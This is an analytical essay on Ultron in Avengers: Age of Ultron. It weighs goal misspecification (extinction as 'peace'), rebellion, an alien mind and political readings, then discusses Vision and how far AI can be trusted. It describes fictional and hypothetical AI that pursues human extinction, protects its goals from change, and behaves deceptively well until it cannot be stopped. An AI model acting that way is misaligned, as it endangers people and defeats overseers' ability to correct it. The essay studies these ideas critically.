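| Do nothing | 5 | 10 million | 0 | 5 |
| Police the world with robots | 1 | 2 million | 100,000 | 1.1 |
| Kill everyone | 0 | 7 billion | 7 billion | 7,000 |

If policies are scored by the number of wars per year afterward, killing everyone ranks first, with zero. The other two policies rank lower because both leave countries that can fight. Scoring by total violent deaths instead makes killing everyone by far the worst choice and the robots the best. Both scores are fairly natural ways to define "peace," and an engineer might pick either.

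The last column adds a penalty for killing to the count of wars. The score is *w* + *pk*, where *w* is the number of wars per year, *k* is the number of people the machine kills, and *p* is the penalty for each death. If *p* is one millionth, killing everyone drops from first place to last, and the robots rank first.

Even a tiny penalty can prevent the extinction. Killing everyone scores better than using the robots only if *p* is below about one seven-billionth, which would make one fewer war per year worth killing the whole human race. If *p* is above one in 25,000, the robots score worse than doing nothing, because the penalty for the people they kill outweighs the benefit of preventing four wars a year. Stark and Rogers could agree on every number in the table, and both reject extinction, but still disagree about the robots if Rogers gave more weight to the people the robots killed.

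Adding the penalty doesn't make the goal safe, however. A machine could put everybody into a permanent sleep. There would be no wars and it would have killed nobody, so it would score zero and beat all three policies. Stark wouldn't want that either. Somebody could add a penalty for putting people to sleep, but the machine might then find another harmful policy that nobody had thought to penalize.

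The total number of violent deaths also has a hidden weakness, because it depends on how far ahead the machine looks. At 100,000 deaths a year, an unpoliced world will pass seven billion violent deaths after 70,000 years, and the world with robots will pass that total after 350,000. A machine that adds up deaths over a long enough future, and doesn't count the lives people lead in the meantime, will therefore prefer to kill all seven billion people today. If Stark had instead asked for the largest possible share of people living in peace, the score after an extinction would be zero divided by zero, and the machine's decision would depend on how someone had programmed it to handle the error.

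Extinction follows from some ways of specifying "peace" but not others, and the audience never learns what Stark and Banner wrote, only how people describe it. J.A.R.V.I.S. speaks of peacekeeping, Ultron of helping the Avengers, and Stark of a suit of armor. Retellings add other versions. Marvel Heroes Library describes an army of robots ensuring "peace and tranquility," while TV Tropes describes a defense force for the Earth. These goals would lead to different results. A machine ordered to defend the Earth might decide that the planet would be better off without people, but killing the Avengers would contradict an order to help them.

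### The case for perverse instantiation

Popular Science suggested that Ultron is a case of perverse instantiation, in which a machine satisfies a stated goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. The description fits much of the story. Stark wants people to be safe, and nobody has tampered with the program to make it wicked. But a world without people has no wars, so extinction would satisfy a request for peace if the request were taken literally enough. Ultron himself tells the Avengers that they meant well but didn't think it through, which is close to a definition of the mistake.

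Ultron, who can quote the Bible and Nietzsche, is clever enough to work out that Stark didn't mean peace through extinction, and he says so. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that a machine may understand that its makers meant something else and carry on regardless, because its final goal is what they wrote rather than what they meant. At the party, Ultron sounds polite and rather sorry for his listeners, as such a machine might.

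Wanda, who has seen inside Ultron's mind, describes him in much the same way. She tells Rogers that Ultron "can't tell the difference between saving the world and destroying it," and asks where he thinks Ultron gets that, meaning from Stark. Apparently she saw that Ultron still thought he was saving the world. If she's right, his good intentions lasted at least until Seoul.

Ultron's own words about peace are harder to reconcile with a literal reading of his goal. Human extinction would bring quiet, but he tells Thor that quiet isn't the same as peace. If he means it, he wants something more than the absence of war, and killing everyone would have to achieve that. He may only be joking at Thor's expense, which would be in character, but this is the only time he comments on the meaning of the goal that supposedly drives him.

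Ultron also says that he has gone beyond the mission, which never happens in perverse instantiation. The broom in *Fantasia* keeps filling the cauldron even when the room is under water. If it abandoned this task, declared itself free and started a war, Mickey would have a different problem, which more careful instructions about the cauldron would not have prevented.

The order may have been too vague to take literally. TV Tropes calls it a "vague imperative," and promises such as "peace in our time" include no definite condition to meet.

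Someone who asks for peace leaves the listener to decide most of what that means. This differs from asking for an empty floor, where a person can get exactly what they asked for and still regret it. On this view, Ultron has to define peace for himself, and nothing stops him from redefining it a few days later.

### One goal or several

TV Tropes gives differing accounts of what Ultron wants. One entry says he is wiping people out to save the world, or perhaps to make them evolve, "or something like that," and another suggests that he may not fully understand his own motives. Christianity Today's May 2015 review describes a change of target, from a vendetta against the Avengers to a judgment on all mankind. Still, it may make sense to treat all of these as one goal.

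People start wars, so a machine whose goal is to end war might begin with the most dangerous people, the Avengers. It might then notice that ordinary people fight too, and try to replace them with better ones. If it couldn't get better people, it might settle for machines. Each step would serve the same goal of peace. Ultron hints at the last step in the church, long before he mentions a world of metal, when he tells the twins that people make children who will supplant them. If he thinks of himself as humanity's child, he could sincerely describe a planet full of Ultrons as the next stage of human evolution.

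This account doesn't fit what Ultron says about survivors. We can usually tell a change of plan from a change of goal by asking what would satisfy the person. A man who can't get a train to Boston and takes the bus still wants to be in Boston, but if he gets off in Albany and says he is happy there, his goal has changed. When Ultron talks about Noah, he needs some people to survive the flood and improve, but when he talks about metal, he needs everyone to die, so no outcome could satisfy both speeches.

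Ultron could still have had a single goal throughout if he was lying in Seoul. Wanda saw everyone dead in his mind, and his talk of opportunities may have been meant to keep two useful allies. He would then have wanted extinction since Seoul at the latest, and the metal would be no surprise. But his speeches would be worthless as evidence of his goal, including the party speech about meaning well, which the case for perverse instantiation relies on.

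A real change of goal would also be awkward for that case. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine will normally protect its goals from change, since a machine that stopped wanting peace would bring about less of it. An Ultron who cared only about peace should therefore have resisted coming to care about evolution instead. Soares would add that if a program does rewrite its goals, something in the original program led it to. That could well be true of Ultron, but then the fault would lie in how Stark and Banner built him rather than in how they worded "peace."

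According to a PopMatters essay, the constant in Ultron's character is his complaint that the Avengers are stagnant and afraid of change. He never describes the better world he is building and hardly ever asks for freedom. He scorns people for having the most versatile substance on the planet and using it "to make a frisbee," by which he means Captain America's shield. The essay concludes that Whedon's own frustrations with making films for Marvel slipped into Ultron's lines. Its evidence is that the dialogue resembles an interview, but similar resemblances could probably be found for most tired writers and most villains. Still, Ultron does pay less and less attention to peace, while he keeps complaining about change from the party to the fight in Seoul. There, according to Shmoop, he accuses Rogers of being terrified by the power to make real change.

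Perverse instantiation describes Ultron well on his first evening but poorly by his last day. At first he may be carrying a well-meant order to a terrible conclusion, but by the time he lifts the city he is pursuing something Stark didn't ask for under any wording.

### *What If... Ultron Won?*

Marvel returned to the question six years later in an episode of *What If...?*, an animated series about how the events of the films might have gone differently. The eighth episode, "What If... Ultron Won?", appeared on Disney+ on September 29, 2021. Matthew Chauncey wrote it and Bryan Andrews directed it. In this version, the Avengers don't stop the upload, and Ultron gets the body that would have become Vision. He kills Stark and most of the other Avengers, then launches the world's nuclear missiles, which wipe out most of humanity.

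Measured by the number of wars, Ultron has nearly succeeded, and a machine whose goal covered only the Earth could stop there or guard the ruins. Then Thanos arrives to collect the gem. Ultron cuts him in half, takes the Infinity Stones Thanos has gathered, and learns how much of the universe is inhabited. He builds an army of robots and a teleporting spaceship, and destroys planet after planet.

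This fits a badly specified goal better than anything he does in the film. If his score counts wars anywhere, each new civilization he learns about makes the score worse and gives him a reason to act against it, even if no one has provoked him. He has also dropped the idea that people should have a chance to improve. Stark presumably meant peace on one planet, and may not have thought he needed to say so.

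Once his mission is complete, Ultron has no purpose. He learns that other universes exist only when he overhears the Watcher, the cosmic being who narrates the series, and he sets out to attack those too. Soares's broom would never run out of purpose, because it can always justify one more bucket. Ultron has a better reason than the broom's to keep going, since Romanoff and Clint Barton, the Avenger known as Hawkeye, are still alive on Earth and hiding from his robots. This Ultron seems to want a mission as much as he wants peace, since a machine that wanted only to end war would have no reason to feel idle once war had ended.

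The episode isn't evidence of what Whedon intended in 2015, because other people wrote it. A. C. Bradley, the series' head writer, felt that Ultron had deserved more screen time, and she and the other writers wanted to show what he could do. A villain who had to keep becoming a bigger threat would need more universes to conquer, whatever his programming was.

Robots of the Ultron design also appear in *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness* (2022), where they serve as guards in another universe and obey their masters. Nobody in the film explains what their makers did differently.

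## Anger, rebellion and the alien gem as rival explanations

Ultron may want to kill everyone because he hates Stark, who made him, which would be a simpler explanation than a badly worded goal. The mind in the gem may also have had its own plans before Stark found it. Or the film may be about weapons and the people they harm, with Ultron as the latest of Stark's weapons. If any of these is the whole explanation, Ultron could still have destroyed a city even if Stark had defined peace perfectly.

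### "I want to kill Daddy"

Whedon's best-known remark on the subject comes from a December 2014 *Entertainment Weekly* article about the coming year's AI films. *Joss Whedon Comments On Artificial Intelligence Aspect Of AVENGERS* (DCMarvelFreshman, 2014) reports that the question was whether the AI we create will destroy us all. "It's our new Frankenstein myth," Whedon said. He described how we make something in our own image and it turns on us, with the pain of "Well, why was I made? I want to kill Daddy."

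In an interview, Joss Whedon turned from artificial intelligence in general to Ultron, saying he couldn't remember another AI film in which the robot was "the most emotionally unstable person in the film," knew three thousand years of history, and was also a pouty teenager. According to ComicBook.com's report of the interview, he drew on Ray Bradbury's "The Small Assassin," in which a newborn murders its parents.

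Whedon had said much the same during the shoot in England that spring. He told *Empire* that Ultron is "not a creature of logic" but a robot who is "genuinely disturbed" (de Semlyen, *Joss Whedon Talks Avengers*). The remark is awkward for anyone who reads Ultron as a misspecified machine, because such a machine could do its damage through logic alone.

Whedon was less definite when a reporter on the set asked him, on June 12, 2014, whether Stark and Ultron were Frankenstein and his monster. In /Film's *On Set Interview*, he replies that the Marvel universe has a lot of Frankensteins, and that Captain America is one of the better-looking ones. He adds that many people, whether they mean good or ill, think they have the next big idea, which "is usually a very bad one." Here he is describing Stark's mistake, and he doesn't mention Ultron's anger.

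James Spader based his performance on the idea of Ultron as a disturbed robot. In GeekDad's *‘Avengers’: James Spader and Paul Bettany on the Movie’s Vision of Ultron* (2015), he recalls Whedon telling him that the Ultron of the comics was just "this raging robot" and that Whedon wanted to build on that. To show what he meant, Whedon wrote him some scenes in which Ultron was by turns threatening, crazy and funny, and quoted Emily Dickinson. Spader later learned that none of these scenes came from the script.

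Spader tends to describe Ultron as childlike. In GamesRadar's *James Spader discusses playing Ultron in Avengers 2*, he calls Ultron "a very powerful, smart child" who changes abruptly within a scene, and also a psychopath. He told The Christian Science Monitor in April 2015 that Whedon had wanted someone "incredibly immature," like a powerful teenager, who could go from funny to frightening to childish while keeping an underlying gravity.

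This is good evidence of what Whedon and Spader were trying to do. But most of it dates from before the film was finished, and a director promoting a blockbuster has good reason to make his villain sound lively. The idea that Ultron is an angry son therefore has to be judged by the film itself.

The rebellion explanation fits the scene in which Ultron buys vibranium from Klaue well. Ultron remarks that you should keep your friends rich and your enemies rich, and wait to find out which is which. Klaue recognizes the saying because Stark once said it to him, and concludes that Ultron is one of Stark's. Enraged, Ultron cuts off Klaue's arm, apologizes, and then shouts at Klaue not to compare him with Stark, adding, "It's a thing with me." When Stark arrives a moment later, he calls Ultron "Junior" and tells him he'll break his old man's heart.

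Then there is the song. At the party, Ultron describes waking up tangled in strings, and he leaves the room singing a line from "I've Got No Strings," from Disney's *Pinocchio* (1940). The first trailer used a sinister version of the same tune. In ScreenCrush's *‘Avengers 2′ Star James Spader on Ultron*, the strings are an obvious metaphor for a robot declaring freedom from his creator. (Pinocchio's own freedom doesn't last the night. He sings the song in a puppet show, and the showman locks him in a cage.)

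Ultron's speech to the twins about people creating their own replacements also belongs here. Partway through, he forgets the word "children" and says "smaller people" before he remembers it. The lapse is strange because he is newly created himself and has absorbed the whole internet.

In the comics, Ultron calls Pym his father, hates him from the start, and models a robot bride, Jocasta, on the mind of Pym's wife, the Wasp. Ultron also builds the Vision to destroy the Avengers, but the Vision turns on him much as Ultron turned on Pym.

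Reviewers readily compared the film to *Frankenstein*. Groucho Reviews opened its 2015 review with the toast "to a new world of gods and monsters" from *Bride of Frankenstein*, and Den of Geek's *Ultron and the meaning of robots and AI in modern sci-fi movies* says the idea of a creation defying its maker's expectations is as old as literature.

Mary Shelley's creature has a much better grievance than Ultron. Victor Frankenstein runs from the room on the night his creature opens its eyes, and the people it meets afterward drive it off with blows and stones. It begs Victor for a companion, but he tears up the half-made body in front of it, and it later kills his bride. Ultron turns on J.A.R.V.I.S. before Stark knows Ultron is awake, so Stark has had no chance to abandon or mistreat him.

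Christianity Today's reviewer finds Ultron "conspicuously human," a child with a child's naiveté and fear who is born sinful, as all children are, and whose first act is essentially a murder, like Cain's. Inborn sin would explain why Ultron kills before he has had time to form a grievance. It would also mean that Stark could not have prevented the murder by being a better father.

### The mind in the gem

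Stark and Banner found the intelligence that became Ultron in the alien gem instead of writing it, so the wording of its peacekeeping mission may hardly matter. If it already had motives of its own, it would make sense to look for the cause of its violence there before checking the mission for ambiguities.

*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* comes close to this view. Its entry describes the AI as living "djinn-like" in the scepter until Stark and Banner put it into the defense network, and says that it has "a mission of its own," which is to save the planet. The entry also calls Ultron a minion of Thanos. The film shows no orders passing between them, but the guess is understandable because Thanos had sent Loki to Earth with the scepter.

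Tom Hiddleston filmed scenes as Loki that Whedon cut, and he said that test audiences who saw Loki in the film had assumed Loki was controlling Ultron. Whedon said he cut the scenes because they didn't work and he didn't want the film to feel overstuffed. The cut also makes Ultron look more like Stark's responsibility.

If the gem had a mission before Stark arrived, the film never reveals it. Ultron tells the party guests that he was asleep, or that he was a dream, and mentions no earlier purpose. He has to ask what his mission is. Someone with his own plan might read Stark's instructions out of curiosity, but he would have no reason to be upset by them.

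Ultron also sounds too much like Stark for the gem to be the whole explanation. He jokes in the middle of fights and repeats Stark's maxims without noticing. An alien intelligence might have picked this up from Stark's files, or from the brain patterns that Marvel's web page mentions, but either way something of Stark got into him. In The Movie Bit's *James Spader Age Of Ultron Interview* (2015), Spader said that Ultron was "self-created to a degree" and credited Banner and Stark with a lot of unintended help.

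The gem is fantasy, but it has some bearing on real machines. In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”* (2018), Nate Soares separates the problem of finding a direction in which a powerful machine would do good from the problem of pointing it in any chosen direction at all. He considers the second more important, and worries that people will end up with "a highly capable system working for reasons no one quite understands." His example is the human brain. Natural selection rewarded it only for passing on genes but produced creatures who fall in love, write music and use birth control, and specifying "reproduce" with perfect clarity would not have changed that.

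The alien gem explanation competes with the explanation that Ultron's goal was badly worded, but it keeps the larger worry that a machine's goals may differ from its makers' goals. Stark faces an extreme form of this problem.

### The name on the shell

Before he was Iron Man, Stark made weapons. In *Iron Man* (2008), he tells a group of American officers that he prefers "the weapon you only have to fire once," and that this is how America does it. He closes the weapons business after he finds that terrorists have his products. Ultron looks like a gentler version of the same idea, a single device meant to end conflict for good.

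Pietro Maximoff tells Ultron that when he and Wanda were ten, a shell came through their building at dinner and killed their parents. A second shell landed in front of the children but didn't explode. They lay under a bed for two days, looking at the word "Stark" painted on the side of the shell, while any shift in the rubble could have set it off.

The plot runs from that shell to Ultron in a few steps. The orphans volunteer for Strucker's experiments because they want to fight back. Wanda gains the power she uses to send Stark hurrying to his lab, and the machine he builds there lifts her city into the sky. On this reading, Sokovia is hit again because a rich man from a powerful country decides how to protect everyone else, and nobody needs to have phrased Ultron's goal badly.

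The opening battle supports the same point more subtly. Stark's Iron Legion lands among the people of Sokovia and announces, "We are here to help," and the crowd throws things at it. Ultron, whom Spader voices along with the Legion, says "I'm here to help" when he silences J.A.R.V.I.S.

Whedon plainly meant some of this. He said the twins let him show the Avengers as something like a world power that comes in and starts fights, which not everybody welcomes even when the cause is just. He also made sure the twins' view of the Avengers "had something to do with Ultron's," according to an interview on the family site Food Fun Family. Asked about Wanda by /Film reporters, he said that being strong but damaged by power described everyone in the movie and might be what the movie was about. He added that when writing a villain he always reaches a point where he thinks the villain is right and the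 Avengers have to go.

It is harder to find critics who agree with him. Raffaele Alberto Ventura's essay in Philosophy Now, *Avengers Age of Ultron*, reads the film politically, but the politics it finds are about machinery. Thor swinging his hammer at a highly evolved machine reminds Ventura of Ned Ludd, the legendary weaver who smashed looms. Ventura concludes that the film isn't Luddite, because the Avengers defeat a technology gone crazy by building a more advanced one.

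The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry, in a version from 2021, denies that the film can have any meaningful politics. Its writer sees Marvel's world as a gated community that no real suffering enters. Sokovia is a made-up place full of shopkeepers and huddled masses, and the villains are never "us." This seems a little unfair to the twins' story about the shell, though the film spends about a minute on that story and much longer on the Hulk fighting Iron Man.

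The political reading also explains the Maximoffs better than it explains Ultron. They have a reason to hate Stark, and Ultron uses that hatred to recruit them. Ultron himself can't be objecting to the arms trade, because he has just made the arms dealer Klaue very rich.

### Which scenes fit which explanation

Different motives should produce different behavior. If Ultron is acting out of anger at Stark, we should expect cruelty that gains him nothing, aimed at Stark or reminders of him. A commenter under DCMarvelFreshman's post saw the problem with this motive months before the film opened, objecting that Ultron had gone from destroying humanity to destroying Tony. If Ultron's goal was badly specified, we should expect harm on whatever scale the goal requires, with little regard for who suffers. If he has a mission of his own, he should ignore Stark's. And if the film is a judgment on Stark's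 arms business, the harm should fall on the people his weapons harmed before.

The attack on J.A.R.V.I.S. doesn't help decide between the explanations, because Banner's (rage) and Rogers's (strategy) are both reasonable. A few seconds earlier, though, Ultron asks J.A.R.V.I.S. why he calls Stark "sir." Ultron doesn't need the answer to pursue any version of peace. The question suggests that he has noticed he has a master and dislikes it, and only the rebellion reading explains it. The same is true when he cuts off Klaue's arm. Ultron has already paid for the vibranium, Klaue is no threat to him, and he gains nothing from the injury, which he doesn't even seem to have intended.

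Ultron's "oh, no" when he looks into his mission counts against these explanations. A son who already wanted to kill his father would have no reason to be dismayed, and neither would an alien with its own agenda. The neuroscientist Godwin (2015) writes in *Building Ultron* that Ultron "seizes on" a directive to protect the planet and uses it to justify human extinction, which makes the directive sound like a pretext. But people use pretexts to persuade others, and Ultron is alone with J.A.R.V.I.S., isn't trying to persuade him of anything, and sounds as if he has received bad news.

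The scale of the plan also counts against simple revenge. Almost none of the seven billion people Ultron means to kill have ever met Stark. Shelley's creature hates his maker too, but he kills only a handful of people and picks most of them because they are close to Victor. A desire for revenge could grow into contempt for the whole species, but something would have to cause that, and the most likely cause is the record of human wars that Ultron reads in his first minute.

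The best scene in support of the gem explanation is Ultron's waking, which nothing in Stark's program accounts for. The political reading is supported by the choice of city. Ultron has a practical reason to work in Sokovia, since Strucker's base is there, but only filmmakers with Stark's old customers in mind would have him drop that particular city on the world.

None of these explanations covers every scene. Anger and a bad goal explain Ultron himself best, but each explains a scene in his first minute that the other can't.

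### A bad temper and a bad goal

Anger and a misspecified goal can explain different parts of Ultron's behavior. If you give the wrong address to a taxi driver who despises you, he may insult you all the way there, but you end up in the wrong place because of the address. Ultron's sulking and jokes could likewise be how he pursues a goal that would be just as deadly without them.

Whedon combined Ultron's anger with his peacekeeping mission. The Mary Sue's *Joss Whedon Talks What He Hopes People Get Out* quotes an interview he gave to Biography.com around his fiftieth birthday, in June 2014. In it, he calls Ultron "a hero gone wrong" who is "not totally sane" and is angry all the time because something is really bothering him. He says Stark and Ultron both face an unsolvable puzzle that has made them a little crazy, and that Ultron is born from Stark's obsession with creating "the perfect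 peace." Whedon had earlier told reporters on the set that Ultron should seem like someone who will never understand that he isn't the hero. Ultron would be unlikely to believe he was the hero if he only wanted to hurt his father.

Ultron's anger at Stark might come from his mission, but what he tells Klaue sounds more like family resentment. Spader told The Movie Bit that Ultron sees Stark as "the absolute defining personification of what is wrong with the world today." A machine that cared about peace might well reach that view from Stark's biography, and would then have a reason to hate him. But Ultron tells Klaue that he can't stand being compared with Stark, and doesn't mention the weapons Stark sold.

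While preparing for the part, Spader noticed that Ultron kept reacting to things that weren't happening in the story. Whedon told him this was intentional, because Ultron's mind is always everywhere, and that this was why he could suddenly become very angry. If so, some of Ultron's outbursts have causes that the film doesn't show, and we should be careful about inferring a motive from any one of them.

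The taxi driver stops being a good comparison if his temper affects the route, and Ultron's temper does affect his actions, at least a little. He cuts off Klaue's arm in anger, and anger may well be why he introduces himself at the party instead of hiding, which would have served him better. But nothing he does out of anger brings the extinction much closer. The vibranium, the robots and the machine under the city all do, and a perfectly calm Ultron would have wanted them too.

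### The broom and the robot

Soares thinks films about hateful machines teach the wrong lesson. He has made fun of people who illustrate every article about AI with a picture of the Terminator. He would rather they used Mickey Mouse because, as he told Nautilus, the broom in *Fantasia* never rebels.

He has a personal reason to distrust explanations based on malice. As a boy, when he saw people do things he would have done only out of malice, he assumed they were malicious. Later he realized they were just different from him. An audience watching a machine kill people may well make the same mistake, since most of us would have to be very angry to kill someone.

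Soares thinks no program can stage the kind of rebellion Ultron suggests when he sings that he has no strings. In his Google talk, Soares also discussed the idea that a clever enough machine will stop filling cauldrons because the task is beneath its intelligence. He said a programmer could build a machine that behaves this way, but could just as well build one that never gets bored. If Ultron does outgrow his mission, the most likely cause is the alien gem, the part of him that Stark and Banner didn't write.

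Godwin objects to Ultron on similar grounds. He thinks a real superintelligence would be opaque to us and might work by gentle nudges over many lifetimes, without dramatic fights. The film's Ultron trades quips with his enemies and settles on a brute-force plan that they can understand and defeat. Godwin finds the comics' Ultron more prescient and more frightening because he begins as an experiment that rapidly improves itself and escapes control.

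The practical danger in such stories is that a viewer who blames Ultron's temper will look for a better-tempered machine. The enchanted broom in *Fantasia* causes a flood without ever being rude to Mickey. A courteous Ultron with the same goal would have been harder to catch, and he gets past J.A.R.V.I.S. during the few minutes when he is courteous.

Soares's objection concerns Ultron's motives, however, and much of the story doesn't depend on them. Mickey borrows the sorcerer's magic hat while the sorcerer is asleep, sets the broom going, and dozes off, much as Stark borrows the scepter before Thor can take it home, leaves the trials running, and goes to a party. When Mickey takes an axe to the broom, every splinter becomes a new broom and goes to fetch water. The Avengers have the same trouble with Ultron's bodies in Sokovia, and they would have had it even if he had not been angry.

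## Vision, the second AI

Destroying Ultron's bodies doesn't kill him as long as he can move to another one over the internet. Stark decides they need a second AI to beat him, and he and Banner use the same gem to make one, again without asking their teammates. This time the result is Vision, who is gentle, likes people and helps to save them. Stark and Banner had hardly changed their methods, so Vision's good character needs an explanation.

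### The body from Seoul

Ultron orders the body for himself. Helen Cho makes it in the Regeneration Cradle, a machine that prints living tissue. Ultron sets the gem in the forehead and begins copying himself in. When Wanda frees Cho from the scepter's control, Cho stops the upload. It is never clear how much of himself Ultron had already copied.

Barton flies the Cradle to New York, where Stark and Banner are supposed to destroy the body inside. But Stark has found J.A.R.V.I.S. and wants to put him in the body. Stark says J.A.R.V.I.S. lost his memory when he escaped Ultron but kept his protocols, and guarded the launch codes without knowing who he was.

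Banner protests that he is caught in a loop and that this is where everything went wrong last time. Stark replies that the others already think he and Banner are mad scientists, so they may as well act like it, and tells him, "We're monsters, buddy." Christianity Today rightly interprets this as Stark admitting a fault, but he admits it in order to persuade Banner to repeat it.

### The fight in the lab

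Rogers walks in with the Maximoff twins and orders Stark and Banner to shut down the Cradle. Banner asks whether Wanda is controlling Rogers, a reasonable question because she sent Banner on a rampage a few days before. Neither side has any evidence about what is in the Cradle beyond Wanda's glimpse of Ultron's plan. Pietro pulls out the cables, and Stark and Rogers fight. Thor then arrives, jumps onto the Cradle and fires lightning into it.

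Thor at least has a reason. After Wanda gave him a hallucination in Johannesburg, he went to investigate it with the astrophysicist Erik Selvig. He returns knowing that the gem is one of the six Infinity Stones and believing that the Avengers can't beat Ultron without it. An essay on /Film describes the moment as a destroyer choosing to create and to trust. That account is generous, since Thor ends his friends' argument over whether to bring Vision to life by doing it himself with lightning.

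So Wanda helps bring about both AIs. Stark hurries to finish Ultron after she shows him his friends dead, and Thor eventually wakes Vision after she shows him his people in the land of the dead.

### Ultron and Vision compared

| | Ultron | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Stark and Banner | Stark and Banner, with a body by Cho and lightning from Thor |
| Source of the mind | The gem and Stark's unfinished program | The gem and J.A.R.V.I.S. |
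| Time taken | Three days | Hours, once they have the body |
| Who knows | Only the makers | Only the makers, until Rogers and the twins walk in |
| Earlier record | None | Years as Stark's assistant |
| Mission | Peacekeeping, as J.A.R.V.I.S. informs him | None that anyone gives him |
| Company on waking | J.A.R.V.I.S., in an empty lab | Seven people, several of whom could fight him |
| View of himself | The one who will save the world | Possibly a monster |

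Stark changes the program, the body, the mission and the source of power all at once, so we can't tell from comparing Vision with Ultron which change made Vision turn out well. Even the missing mission is less of a difference than it looks, because Stark still has a purpose in mind, though nobody tells Vision what it is when he is created. Calliq describes the second project as another try at the peaceful program Ultron was supposed to be, and Stark says much the same to Banner.

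Self-doubt seems to be the clearest difference in character between Vision and Ultron. Vision tells the Avengers that he may be a monster and doesn't think he would know it if he were, while Ultron never says anything like this. But Whedon had described Vision differently in an interview with *SFX* magazine that Collinson (2015) reported in *Joss Whedon discusses The Vision and Ultron from Avengers*. Whedon said that Vision isn't caught up in the team's bickering and self-doubt, and that he arrives "very certain," though "we're not certain what he's certain of!" He liked how Paul Bettany's gentle performance could leave you wondering whether Vision might murder you.

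The two descriptions may be compatible, since Vision is sure that Ultron has to be stopped but unsure what he himself is. The word "monster" is weaker evidence of modesty than it seems, though. According to Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Earth's Mightiest Monsters* (2015), every Avenger except Hawkeye calls himself or herself a monster at some point in the film, if one includes Thor, who only sees himself as one in his hallucination. Vision is partly just talking like a member of the team, but he adds that he might not be able to tell whether he is a monster.

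Bettany, who had voiced J.A.R.V.I.S. since *Iron Man*, was interested in the same danger. At Comic-Con in July 2014, he described Vision as a newborn who is omnipotent and totally naive, and said this made Vision's moral choices complex. He also thought Vision felt paternal toward some of the others, particularly Wanda.

### Thor's hammer

Rogers asks Vision whether he is on their side. Vision answers that it isn't that simple, which is poorly received. Banner starts to say what will happen if Vision turns out to be the monster Ultron meant to make. Vision asks what they would do, and nobody has an answer. He says there may be "no way to make you trust me," but that they need to leave anyway, and hands Thor his hammer.

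Stark, Banner and Barton weren't worthy to lift this hammer at the party, and Rogers barely moved it. Bam Smack Pow's *Do You Trust Me Now?* (2015) says that the Avengers don't believe Vision's declarations after what Ultron did, and that the hammer then proves his intentions are noble. Most viewers probably took the scene that way. The British Film Institute's review describes him as "casually proving himself morally beyond reproach."

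Developers of real AI systems have no test like Thor's hammer. They can question a system, watch it work and study what goes on inside it, but a deceptive system may also give the right answers. The machine Bostrom describes, which behaves well until nobody can stop it, would pass any early test of its behavior but fail the hammer test, which depends on the holder's character. The Avengers also have Wanda, who can look into an artificial mind and see a plan for human extinction. Vision invites her to look again, but Barton says her approval means nothing to him.

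Even the hammer has its limits as a test:

- It rejects nearly everyone. If Vision had failed to lift it, the Avengers would have learned only that he was no better than they were.
- It comes too late. By the time he picks it up, Vision is already awake, loose and armed with an Infinity Stone.
- It can't promise anything about next year. In *Thor* (2011), Thor himself loses the ability to lift the hammer after he starts a needless war, and regains it when he is ready to die for other people.

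Vision's ability to lift Thor's hammer doesn't show that he is competent either. In *Captain America: Civil War*, he aims a beam at Sam Wilson but hits his own ally James Rhodes, who falls and is partially paralyzed.

KingRainbow (2015), in *How Can [SPOILER] Be Worthy?*, a fan editorial published three days after the American release, suggests that Vision can lift the hammer because he is a machine. Rogers and Stark already make this argument as a joke in one of the film's last scenes, when they tell Thor that an elevator could also carry the hammer upstairs without being fit to rule Asgard. If they are right, the team learned nothing about Vision when he lifted the hammer.

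They are probably wrong that Vision can lift the hammer just because he is a machine. In *Thor*, a man chains the hammer to his pickup truck and tears the back off the truck, although that could be because the driver was unworthy. TV Tropes has a better explanation: Vision is worthy because he simply wants to protect life, while someone like Stark would start thinking about using the hammer to power the world. But that explanation treats having one simple purpose as a virtue, and Stark gave Ultron a simple purpose too.

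In ComicBook.com's *Whedon On Avengers*, Whedon says the scene came from a "Do you know what would be cool?" moment, and he calls it "the cheer moment of the film." He didn't design it as an answer to the problem of trusting AI. The party game with the hammer was already in the story and had "unknowingly set it up." The payoff is excellent, but it contradicts Vision's most serious point about trust, that there may be no way to earn it, about ten seconds after he makes it.

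### J.A.R.V.I.S.'s years of service

Stark could reply that he never needed the hammer, because J.A.R.V.I.S.'s good record was already evidence about the program he put into the body.

A good record is weak evidence that an assistant is friendly if a hostile one would probably have behaved well too. Suppose Stark starts with even odds that J.A.R.V.I.S. is friendly, and that a friendly program always behaves well. If a hostile program would have a 90 percent chance of producing the same record, because Stark could switch it off, then years of good service raise the probability that J.A.R.V.I.S. is friendly only to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53 percent. The numbers are invented, but the result will be similar for any hostile program that would usually behave well while Stark could still switch it off.

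Ultron makes a related point in the forest at the end of the film, when he says that Stark asked for a savior and settled for a slave. Shmoop concedes that Ultron isn't totally wrong, since J.A.R.V.I.S. was always at Stark's command, and wonders whether J.A.R.V.I.S. had enough emotional awareness to resent it. A servant's obedience doesn't tell you much about what he will do once he is free and stronger than his master.

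But J.A.R.V.I.S. was free for a few days. After Ultron's attack he had no supervisor and no memory of his job, and he spent the time keeping Ultron away from the world's nuclear missiles. If only one hostile program in ten would have done that, the same 50 percent chance that he was trustworthy rises to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent. This is much better evidence than his years as a butler. Stark mentions it to Banner but not to Rogers, whom it might have persuaded, and the two men fight instead.

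None of this shows that the gem was safe to use, and it didn't when Ultron was created either. Nor does it show that the body was safe, since Ultron had already uploaded part of himself into it. Vision himself says he is neither Ultron nor J.A.R.V.I.S. Audiences may have trusted him more readily than they should have because he speaks with J.A.R.V.I.S.'s voice.

### The side of life

When Rogers presses him, Vision says that he is on the side of life and that Ultron isn't. Calliq glosses "life" in brackets as the Avengers. The plot works out that way, but Vision's statement puts him on the Avengers' side only for as long as they are on the side of life. He seems to mean it. In *Civil War* he argues that the team's strength invites challenges, which lead to conflict and then catastrophe. Ultron took a similar view of the Avengers at the party and concluded that they had to die, while Vision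 concludes that a United Nations panel should supervise them.

As an instruction to a machine, "be on the side of life" would be about as bad as "keep the peace." A handful of garden soil holds more living things than there are people on Earth, so a machine that counted organisms would give people almost no weight. A machine that counted only human lives might force people to breed, or lock them up where nothing could hurt them. Ultron could also claim to be on the side of life, since he says he wants humanity to evolve, and when he promises a planet of metal, he describes the metal as living.

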